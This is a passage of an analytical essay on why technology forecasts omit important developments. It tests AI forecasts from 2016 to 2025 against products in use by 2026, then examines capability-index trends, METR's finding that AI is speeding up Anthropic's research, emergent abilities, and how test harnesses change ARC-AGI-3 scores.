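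The delay is understandable. Data take time to collect and publish, and forecasters often borrow assumptions from specialists in other fields without knowing how old they are. It is also hard to tell whether a few surprising years are the start of a new trend or a temporary departure from the old one, so a forecaster who waits for more data isn't necessarily being careless.

An outdated assumption about a technology's price can lead a forecaster to leave out some of its uses, whereas an outdated birth rate only makes a population forecast inaccurate. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and its price halves every two years. After twenty years, or ten halvings, it will cost about $98. A forecaster who thinks the price will stop falling after two halvings will expect it to cost $25,000, and will probably list uses in factories and hospitals but leave out every use in the home, along with the products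 that depend on home use.

| Years from now | Price if the halving continues | Price if it stops after two halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $3,125 | $25,000 |
| 20 | $98 | $25,000 |

The two forecasters' prices are identical for the first four years, so checking the forecast against early results would not reveal the mistake. By the end of those four years, the list of uses may already be published.

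The low early estimates of demand for computers seem to support the general mechanism better than they support assumption drag. People were thinking of a machine that filled a room, and before the transistor they were right that computers were large and costly. It would be assumption drag only if forecasters kept that belief after good evidence against it had appeared. The 1937 committee's average of 50 years for an invention to become important may also have been out of date, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the committee's list.

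Outdated assumptions can also lead forecasters to predict things that don't happen. Someone who assumes that energy will keep getting cheaper, as many writers did in the 1950s, may predict personal aircraft and artificial moons. Whether a forecast includes too little or too much depends on which assumption is outdated.

### Who decides what goes on the list?

Some omissions have little to do with how a forecaster thinks, because other people have already narrowed the subject, starting with whoever commissioned the forecast. These exclusions cause problems when nobody states them. Forecasters studying military technology will naturally consider weapons, vehicles and sensors, but they may never discuss products that civilians will develop and soldiers will later depend on. Several of the ten categories that O'Hanlon added to his second forecast, such as 3D printing and networks of connected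 devices, owe a great deal to civilian industry.

The choice of experts also limits what forecasts include. The National Research Council says that many forecasts come from small groups of people who are similar in age, education, culture or language. It warns against relying on Western experts and sources, who may assume that everyone else shares their beliefs and values. It also says that forecasters often make the mistake of asking only older, well-established experts, who may expect later generations to want what today's users want. For example, they may expect people to keep preferring paper books to electronic ones, or meeting in person to meeting online. An expert who prefers paper books might know that electronic books are possible but leave them out because they seem unattractive.

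Established companies may have a similar problem. The council quotes Gerard Tellis, a business researcher, who argues that leading firms lose their position because they fail to see the mass market and are unwilling to move resources towards it, not because of new technology alone. A panel drawn from those firms could therefore include the technology but omit the cheap version that most people will buy.

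The council supports these claims with reasoning and with research on age and culture, but it doesn't measure how many technologies a more varied panel would have added. The best evidence that the choice of author matters may be how little the five sources in Kott and Perconti's sample overlapped. But the sources also differed in length and purpose, so the authors' backgrounds can't fully explain the small overlap. Adding more atomic physicists to Kleppner's panel probably wouldn't have helped it foresee what the laser would do for their field, although a different kind of expert might have.

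Organisers then decide which suggestions to keep. Gordon and Helmer, for example, set aside 22 of the science panel's own suggestions after the second round. They may have had good reasons, since a questionnaire has to be a reasonable length, but the organisers made that choice, not the experts. In Japan's national Delphi surveys, committees for each field draw up the topics before the main questionnaire goes out. The thousands of people who answer can correct the committees' dates but have much less influence over which topics are included, so even a very large survey can depend on what a few dozen people think of.

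Delphi surveys also discourage unusual suggestions, since respondents often move towards the group's answers. The National Research Council warns that combining many perspectives can produce consensus at the expense of variety. Consensus is useful when a group is estimating a date, because individual errors partly cancel out, but it is less useful when the group is compiling a list, because an item only one person suggests may be something everyone else missed.

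Secrecy can keep a technology off a list even when some of the experts know about it. By 1937, the British government had been funding secret work on radar for two years, and the American armed forces were running their own experiments. A member of the 1937 committee who knew about this work could not have described it in a published report. But secrecy only partly excuses the omission, because outsiders could have known from Hülsmeyer's patent that radio waves could detect a ship. They couldn't easily have known how quickly the military versions were improving.

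Fear of ridicule kept the rocket builders at Caltech quiet, and it could affect forecasters too. Listing a strange technology that never arrives is a visible mistake, whereas an expert who omits one that does arrive has usually made the same mistake as many others.

### The need for questions that can be settled

Online forecasting platforms, where people put probabilities on future events and are scored for accuracy, narrow the list differently. Each question needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer, so somebody has to name or describe a development before anyone can forecast it. If the most important invention of a year had no question, the members' scores would not suffer. A platform has the advantage over a book that somebody can add a question as soon as a new technology attracts attention, but by then it is too late for the long warning that a twenty-year forecast could have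 given.

Research on expert judgment has a similar limitation. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, divide forecasting into four stages: defining the problem, choosing a method, applying it and evaluating the results. They find that the first stage has received relatively little attention in the techniques risk analysts use to obtain estimates from experts. In most of that work, somebody has already defined the problem and decided what kind of judgment the experts should give. The main exception they describe is scenario planning, in which participants build a model of the problem as they go. For technology forecasts, this means that researchers know much more about how to improve the probabilities for the entries on a list than about how to improve the list itself.

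The methods for finding good experts make this hard to change. Bolger and Wright describe one by Hanea and colleagues that uses yes-or-no questions about world politics. The questions must be relatively short-term because the organisers use the outcomes to select and weight the experts. Another method, by Roger Cooke, ranks experts by their performance on "seed questions", whose answers the organisers can check. Bolger and Wright report a suggestion that short-term forecasts could serve as seeds for longer-term ones. This might identify people who give sensible probabilities, but they would not obviously be good at naming technologies that others had missed.

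Bolger and Wright have also argued that experts judge uncertainty well only if their work gives them a chance to learn how. Weather forecasters can compare their predictions with the next day's weather. Long-range technology forecasters get very little feedback, and almost none about what they left out.

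## What did earlier AI forecasts leave out?

Most AI forecasts from the past ten years are for dates that have only just passed or are still to come. It is too early to count all their false positives, since a predicted technology that doesn't exist in 2026 may still appear by 2030. But a product now in common use that a forecast for 2030 never mentioned already counts as an omission.

This section examines a small sample of five well-known forecasts. Stone, Brooks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2016) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project known as AI100. That year, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The other three are a 2019 report by the engineer Eric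 Drexler, a 2021 blog post by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025.

The list to hold them against has seven entries, all in common use by 2026:

- general chat assistants, which answer questions and write text on almost any subject
- text-to-image generators
- coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision
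- plain-language prompts, meaning instructions in ordinary words as the normal way to operate a model
- reasoning models, which spend extra inference-time compute (the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer) on working through a problem
- downloadable model weights, the learned numbers that let other people run a model on their own hardware
- AI companions, which people use for friendship or romance

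This list isn't a fair test of *AI 2027*, because all seven items on it were already available when that forecast appeared. Drexler's report is also a poor fit, because it argues about the form advanced AI will take and doesn't claim to survey products. The table therefore covers the other three forecasts.

| Product | Stone and colleagues, 2016 | AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Kokotajlo, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
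| General chat assistants | By function: free-form dialogue | By function: answers to open-ended questions | Named |
| Text-to-image generators | By function: 3D scenes from text | No match | No match |
| Coding agents | No match | By function: short Python programs | By function: builds a website on request |
| Plain-language prompts | By function: more than "stylized requests" | By function: questions in ordinary language | Named |
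| Reasoning models | No match | No match | By function: models that run longer before answering |
| Downloadable weights | No match | No match | No match |
| AI companions | By function: companion robots | No match | Named |

The survey had a fixed list of tasks, so "no match" means the item was not on the list. For the two prose forecasts, "no match" is a weaker finding, because it means only that no passage clearly fits. The entries for Stone and colleagues come from the chapters on research trends and on uses of AI, where the panel made its forecasts.

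If functional descriptions count, the 2016 panel covered four of the seven (0.57), the survey three (0.43) and Kokotajlo five (0.71). The panel and the survey covered none, and Kokotajlo three (0.43), if only named products count.

### The panel expected many separate systems

The 2016 panel had seventeen members from universities, companies, law and economics. Their task was to look fifteen years ahead at a typical North American city, and they left out military uses. According to Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, the panel and its parent committee wanted the report mainly to start conversations about how society might shape the technology, rather than to list products. Still, the committee hoped in its preface that the report would be useful for "both its failures and successes" as a prediction.

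The panel came close to describing the chat assistant several times. In the healthcare chapter, it looked forward to "true cognitive assistants" that support free-form dialogue with clinicians. In the entertainment chapter, it expected people to talk to robots and other systems, in a constrained way at first and then increasingly as they would to a human. In the chapter on research trends, it noted that specialists in language processing were already moving towards systems that can hold a conversation. But it tied each of these to a particular profession or device, and did not describe a single program that someone could ask about a rash, a history essay and a tax form.

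Stone and colleagues went through the uses of AI one at a time, in eight chapters from transport to entertainment, which left no natural place for a tool useful in all eight. They had a good reason for this structure. They found no "general purpose" AI in 2016, and observed that each application took years of specialised research and "a careful, unique construction". If that remained true, a forecaster could reasonably consider each use separately.

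This looks a little like Ascher's assumption drag, but the panel's assumption was accurate at the time. It stopped being accurate well before 2030. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Once one model could handle many tasks, someone with a new use in mind could often start by writing a prompt instead of spending years building a system.

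The panel also expected change to be gradual. It wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue", but also that small improvements in technique, computing power or data can occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fits the second statement quite well, since OpenAI made it by further training a model it already had. In its 2016 report, the panel warned that something like this could happen but did not say what it would be.

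In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also expected many systems, but for different reasons. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals, and proposed that AI would grow as a collection of services, including services that develop new services. A coding agent fits that description, as does everything else on the list of seven. But "comprehensive AI services" has the same weakness as O'Hanlon's heading for computer software, since almost any product would fit it.

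OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model, about a month after Drexler's report. In a later post, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he compared his old claims with what had happened. He had argued that the direct path to much faster AI progress was for AI to help develop other AI, with no system needing to modify itself. He now pointed to language models generating training data for other language models, which counts in his favour. He also conceded that the technology had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated, so he could be broadly right about how the industry would organise its work without having foreseen its main product.

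### Companions, pictures and code

Like Roger Bacon and *Popular Mechanics*, the panel predicted the right function but the wrong equipment when it came to AI companions. It noted that more than half a dozen start-ups were developing home robots, mainly for social interaction, and expected future systems to show emotion and empathy. The companions people now use are mostly software on a phone.

The reason is in the entertainment chapter, which AI100 has republished as *Imagining the Future (Annotated)*. The panel observed that the information revolution had so far happened mostly in software, and expected more of the coming innovation to be in hardware. Yet in its chapter on home robots, the panel called progress disappointingly slow and warned that reliable machines are hard to build. So it tied companionship to hardware, the part of the industry it had the least confidence in.

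Software companions already existed. Microsoft had launched XiaoIce, a chatbot designed to keep people company, in China in 2014. The panel could fairly ignore it because the panel's concern was North American cities. But one of the panel's footnotes, on a different subject, cites a newspaper article about an autistic boy who had befriended Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

Counting text-to-image generators as a match is generous. The panel mentioned WordsEye, a program that builds a 3D scene from a written description, as something ordinary users could already enjoy. For the future, it described better tools for composing music or choreographing a dance, and "AI-created media" in general. A few months earlier, researchers had published a neural network that drew small pictures of birds and flowers from captions. The panel could have connected these developments, but it gave entertainment two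 pages and transport more than six, including a great deal about self-driving cars.

Coding agents are the clearest gap in the panel's report. The chapter on employment says that AI could soon affect radiologists, truck drivers and gardeners, and that it had already automated some of the work of first-year lawyers, but it doesn't mention programmers. Programming appears in the chapter on education, where toy robots teach it to children and software helps mark students' assignments. Somebody on a panel with so many computer scientists must have known about research on programs that write programs, which goes back decades.

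The AI Impacts survey did better here, since it at least included software that writes software. One of its tasks was to write short, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given a definition of a sorted list and some examples. This is a much smaller job than a coding agent's, which may involve working across thousands of files, running tests and fixing what fails. Another task was to write a high-school history essay good enough for a high grade, which the median respondent expected AI to do by 2026.

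The other 30 tasks include folding laundry, assembling Lego, winning at poker and composing a hit song. The 352 researchers who took part could only predict when AI would do the tasks they were given, and none of those tasks involved drawing a picture from a description or keeping somebody company.

Reasoning models are a different case, because the panel came close to ruling them out. It predicted that people would concentrate on what machines could not do as well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". Assessors could mark that forecast wrong, as they could the 1940 verdict on gas turbines. The panel also knew of an example of the underlying technique. AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, searched through possible continuations before each move, so it used computation on every decision as well as in training. Stone and colleagues discussed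 AlphaGo but credited its success largely to how it had learned. Neither they nor the survey's designers extended the idea of using more computation per decision to programs that use language.

By 2016, at least researchers could download model weights, and they had been sharing trained image-recognition networks for about two years. But the panel expected home robots to pool their data and receive improvements through the cloud, which keeps the manufacturer in control.

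Early forms of nearly everything on the list therefore existed when the panel reported, though, like the transistor patent, they are easier to pick out in hindsight. Plain-language prompts may be the exception. People could already type a sentence into WordsEye or speak one to Siri, but the idea of giving a general model a new task just by describing it became familiar only with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

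AI100 plans to publish a new report every five years, which partly remedies such omissions. Its second report (Littman et al., 2021) discussed large language models and computer-generated images at some length. A reader following the series would have lacked coverage of these topics for five years, rather than until 2030 with the 2016 report alone.

### Kokotajlo's history of the future

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a blog post, is the strongest counter-example to the idea that forecasters always miss the important products. Kokotajlo set out to write the most realistic detailed history he could of 2022 to 2026. He wrote the history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on. He thought most stories about the future suffer from being written backwards from an ending the author has already chosen.

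Writing a forecast year by year helps the forecaster leave less out. An expert who lists breakthroughs can stop at the device, but someone who has put chatbots in 2022 has to decide what people do with them in 2023. In Kokotajlo's scenario, chatbots gain paying users, a stereotype develops of lonely young men whose only friend is a chatbot, and by 2026 people play video games with AI characters who are also their friends. He named prompt programming as a skill with its own software libraries. He also imagined assistants that would buy a USB stick or build a personal website on request, in effect describing a coding agent. For 2025, he wrote that making models bigger had gone out of fashion and that the exciting work was making them run longer before they answered. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

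That is an impressive list for August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The two gaps seem to be text-to-image generators and downloadable weights. Kokotajlo expected companies to train models on images and video, but not that millions of people would use such models to make pictures. His users download a new version of their AI friend every month, but they get a finished product rather than weights they can modify. Both technologies already existed when he wrote the post. OpenAI had shown DALL-E, which draws pictures from captions, seven months earlier, and a group of volunteers called EleutherAI had released the weights of a fairly capable language model in June 2021.

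He also predicted chatbots but underrated them. In his forecast, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but not much use for anything important, and their growth has slowed by 2024 because most people who want one already have one. In December 2024, OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users of ChatGPT. A reader who planned around the post would have prepared for a craze among enthusiasts and been surprised when chatbots became a general office tool, though this isn't an omission by the strict definition because he did mention them.

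The blogger Scott Alexander's review of Kokotajlo's post, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, is typical of how people judge it. Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027* and so had an interest in his co-author's record, joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat human players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not materialise. Because this kind of review checks only the statements Kokotajlo made, it would not reveal that he left out image generators.

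Kokotajlo had some advantages over the 2016 panel. He looked five years ahead instead of fifteen, and five years is too short to count as long-range by Muehlhauser's standard. GPT-3 was already a year old, so he could see that one model would do many jobs. The fairest comparison would be with other people writing in 2021 about 2026. He wrote the post for a workshop on such stories, and scoring every story from the workshop against the same list would help to separate the effect of his method from that of his talent or luck.

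### Grading what AI 2027 did say

*AI 2027* is more detailed than any of the earlier forecasts, with figures for benchmark scores, company revenues and much else. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but that working a story out in detail and offering specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones, is valuable. The detail made it possible to grade the scenario before its main events were due.

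In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that the quantitative measures, taken together, had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario spread over twelve months would take a little over eighteen.

A single figure like this doesn't show why its components scored as they did. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a reply from the scenario's side explained that one component, with a score of 80%, was the average of a company's revenue and its valuation. Revenue was ahead of the prediction, so valuation must have pulled the average down. Another component, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, scored 17%. The reply attributed this mostly to a revised estimate of how large the speed-up had been to begin with, and much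 less to slower growth.

According to the AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* came out before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Without that evidence, the scenario overestimated the speed-up from AI in early 2025. By late 2025 the authors thought the speed-up had reached about the level they had assumed for the start of the year. The 65% therefore partly reflects the scenario's error about conditions when it was written, rather than an error in predicting later progress.

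Some stated predictions cannot be graded. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can confirm a prediction that a model is "aligned" (reliably pursues the goals its developers intend) until something goes badly wrong. Another questioned whether scores on coding tasks show skill at software engineering, which involves much more than completing tasks one by one.

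Grading a scenario's predictions doesn't account for what the scenario left out. Suppose a scenario predicts three measures, and they advance at 50%, 65% and 80% of the expected pace. The average is 65%. If the most important AI product of the year is one the scenario never mentioned, the average is still 65%, because the new product has no predicted value to compare with the real one. The forecasters could publish honest gradings every six months and never notice the omission.

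Identifying what these five forecasts left out would require a separate list of the main developments in AI since April 2025, and the published gradings don't include one.

### How much depends on the list?

The scores in the table would change with a different list. All seven entries concern software that people use directly, and six of them grew out of, or now depend on, language models. A transport planner might add driverless taxis, which now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and a radiologist might add software that helps to screen medical images. The 2016 panel named both, while Kokotajlo's post mentions self-driving cars only as an example of past hype. These two reasonable additions would reverse the ranking, raising the panel's score from 0.57 to 0.67 and lowering Kokotajlo's from 0.71 to 0.56.

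The entries also overlap. Anyone who predicted a general chat assistant had more or less predicted plain-language prompts too, so they get credit twice for one idea. The list also mixes entries defined by what they do with entries defined by how they work, since reasoning models are a technique and downloadable weights are a way of distributing a product.

The choice of forecasts matters at least as much. Kokotajlo's post is in the sample because it is famous, and it is famous largely because so much of it came true. The many forgotten scenarios from the same period would probably score lower, and an average over five well-known documents doesn't account for them. The sample can support a narrower claim, that two groups with excellent access to expertise in 2016 did not mention coding agents or reasoning models in anything like their present form, while one careful writer in 2021 described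 both.

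## Which omissions distort forecasts of AI capabilities?

Kokotajlo's 2021 post left out text-to-image generators, but that would not have misled anyone who used it to predict how well AI would write programs. Many omissions are harmless in this way. A rule of thumb with two parts helps to pick out the others. An omission distorts a forecast if:

1. the quantity that the forecaster wants to predict depends on the missing thing, and
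2. the trend that the forecaster is extending doesn't already include the effect of such things.

A trend makes up for unnamed inventions only as long as they add about as much as earlier inventions did. On Kott's weapons curve, this was true until about 1830.

### Extending an index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, meeting in April 2024, to the best score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025. The rate of improvement nearly doubled at that point, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

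Suppose a forecaster had extended the earlier line. The index stood at 127.6 in April 2024, and September 2026 is 2.4 years later:

127.6 + 2.4 × 8 = 146.8

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167. The forecast was 20 points too low, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 147 in April 2025, more than sixteen months ahead of the forecast.

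| Rate assumed from April 2024 | Points a year | Result for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range for the earlier rate | 6 | 142 |
| Best estimate of the earlier rate | 8 | 147 |
| High end of the range | 11 | 154 |
| Rate after the break | 15 | 164 |
| Actual score | | 167 |

A cautious forecaster who used the whole range for the earlier rate would still have been at least 13 points short.

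The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody could have made this forecast at the time. Epoch AI introduced the index only in 2025, and it located the break retrospectively by trying 5,000 possible dates and keeping the best fit. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. In the data available in April 2024, progress seemed, if anything, to be slowing, since the best score had risen by only 1.4 points in the previous thirteen months.

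### Were reasoning models the missing thing?

Whatever made the index rise faster meets both parts of the test. Reasoning models are the leading candidate, and the 2016 forecasts had missed them too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, testing how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of the measures, the best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

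OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break and a few weeks after the end of its 90% interval. This gap may be an artefact of the method. The first analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not show a sudden jump and would have placed the break earlier if there was one. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted reasoning models and other models separately, with rates of about 14 and 6 points a year respectively. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. The estimated break in April is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

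A harder problem is that the cause of the acceleration is not established, because several things changed within a few months. Developers used more computation for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI says these changes are correlated but not identical, and that several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well as the pair of lines. The researchers behind the index have also acknowledged, on Epoch AI's page about it, that real accelerations may be more continuous than a method with a single break assumes.

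A forecaster who had mentioned reasoning models in April 2024 would have had reason to doubt that the earlier rate of improvement would continue, but would still have had to guess how many points a year the models would add.

Once the data included reasoning models, a straight line predicted the best score closely. That score was 155.1 in December 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual figure. This forecast would have left out every new training method from the first eight months of 2026, but the omission would hardly have mattered because the slope already allowed for about that much progress from new methods.

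The index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, and so does the claim "twice as fast". Stretching the scale differently could make the break larger or smaller. *General capability*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The missed forecast is less sensitive to the scale than the ratio is, since it can be stated in terms of models. The forecaster would have expected a model about as capable as o3 and got GPT-6 Astra.

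### When AI speeds up AI research

The trend line that fit until September 2026 may already be out of date. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, after eleven weeks of access to its staff and internal data. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

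If METR is right, a trend fitted to the years before October 2025 includes only the modest help that AI gave researchers then. Drexler described AI helping to develop AI in 2019, and *AI 2027* quantified the effect. But a straight-line forecast leaves it out unless the forecaster adds it, and forecasters who did consider it may have underestimated it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

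Anthropic's progress could nearly double in speed while Epoch AI's index stayed on its trend line partly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single jump in 2026 and no change in the rate of progress. A forecast based on public models therefore omits the best models that exist. This omission matters much more for forecasts of what AI companies can do than for forecasts of what customers can buy.

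Catching up may be another reason, since a company improves faster than the frontier while it is closing a gap. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best model was more than 3 points behind OpenAI's in early October 2025, but Anthropic had the lead by June 2026.

METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. The evidence casts doubt on a straight line from 2025 but doesn't show how much steeper the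 line should be.

### Single capabilities

A forecaster can predict Epoch AI's index correctly and still not know which tasks AI will be able to do. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, in which players must work out both the rules and the goal. The table compares three OpenAI models' ARC-AGI-3 scores, all measured under the same test conditions, with their places on the index.

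| Model | Release | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 159 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 62.7% |

The index rose by 8 points, about what its trend implies for half a year. Over the same period, the puzzle score went from almost nothing to well over half. Nobody could have predicted the second change from the first. The benchmark's designers write in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that they had expected an AI able to solve the games to still need many more moves than a person. In one set of runs, however, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

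*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) points out that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters (the learned numbers inside the model), but that particular skills can improve abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got about 8% and the one with 175 billion about 80%. A forecaster who had only the smaller models and an accurate forecast of the loss would have had little reason to expect the largest model to add so well.

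Other researchers soon called such skills "emergent", and a dispute followed over whether the jumps were real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of them came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer has four digits, a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. Then

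chance that the whole answer is right = *p*⁴

If *p*, the model's chance of getting each digit right, is 0.30, the model gets 0.8% of its answers entirely right. At 0.55 it gets 9%, and at 0.95 it gets 81%. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

This helps forecasters, who can track the steadier measure and convert it into the score that leaps. The leap still matters, because an accountant has no use for a sum with only three of its four digits right. This approach also works only for skills that somebody has already decided to measure. Ganguli and colleagues also worried about skills that nobody knows a model has until users discover them, and changing how a test is scored can't reveal those.

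Benchmarks for existing skills are a poor guide to when AI will gain a new one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 who might have extended a chart of speech recognition scores by two years but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

Leaving something out can also make a forecast of a single capability too high. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's report, an index based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not aimed at such conditions. There was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, however, so the analysis might have missed an acceleration. The three measures that accelerated lean heavily on mathematics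 and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. A forecaster who saw the general index speed up and doubled the expected pace of every capability would leave out this reason for the speed-up, and so might overestimate progress on tasks without checkable answers.

Asking experts directly about one benchmark does not remove the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and skilled forecasters, reports that experts expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and that a model scored 33%. One question isn't enough to judge how accurate the experts are in general. The error also doesn't show that they overlooked something, because they may have considered everything relevant and underrated it.

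### What surrounds the model

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. People can improve the harness after training ends, so a forecast based only on new models omits a source of progress.

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) tried to put such improvements on a common scale. These post-training enhancements, as they called them, included better prompts, access to tools, extra fine-tuning (a short further round of training) and programs that choose the best of several answers. For each one, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without it. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly,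 and 55% when it can use a search engine. If reaching 55% by training alone would have taken five times the computation, the gain is 5. Most of the enhancements they examined had gains above 5, and some above 20, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

Those figures describe models from before reasoning became standard, and each applies only to its own benchmark. More recent results are in different units, but the effects are no smaller. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the benchmark's puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI changed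 two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and long records were summarized. The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI had an interest in the result because it sells the interface that has these settings. But ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra under both arrangements itself. Its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes a model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's developer designed. In the table, reasoning effort is a setting for how much inference-time compute the model may use.

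| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra computation makes a large difference with the standard harness, but more isn't always better, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the developer's harness, it makes almost no difference, perhaps because there is hardly any room left for improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra without reasoning in the developer's harness beat Astra at full effort in the standard one by 34 points. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the effects of the model, the computation and the harness separately and add them up.

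Press coverage almost immediately mixed scores from two different harnesses. The comparison that spread, which TNW admits appeared in its own coverage, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the gap came from running Astra in a different harness.

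Suppose that in spring 2026 a forecasting platform had asked what the best ARC-AGI-3 score would be in September. The question would have had two defensible answers, 37 points apart, and a forecaster who extended a series of Standard scores could have been right about one and badly wrong about the other. Leaving out the harness meets both parts of the test, because the answer depends on the harness and a series made with one fixed harness can't include the effect of changing it. A series in which testers give each model the best harness available at the time is safer in this respect, because its slope includes past improvements in harnesses, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from the models.

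Models have also begun to write parts of their own harness. In a third arrangement, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and it wrote maze solvers, planners and programs to check its predictions against the game. In one game it started with a navigation program, then added others for combat and moving guards. A forecast that treats the harness as something people add afterwards will miss such improvements.

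### Kinds of task that the tests lack

The discussion so far concerns forecasts of test scores, but people usually want to know what work AI will be able to do. Scores can't establish whether AI will be able to do tasks that no test includes. A trend in scores can't include the effect of those tasks either, so the second part of the rule doesn't protect forecasts from this omission.

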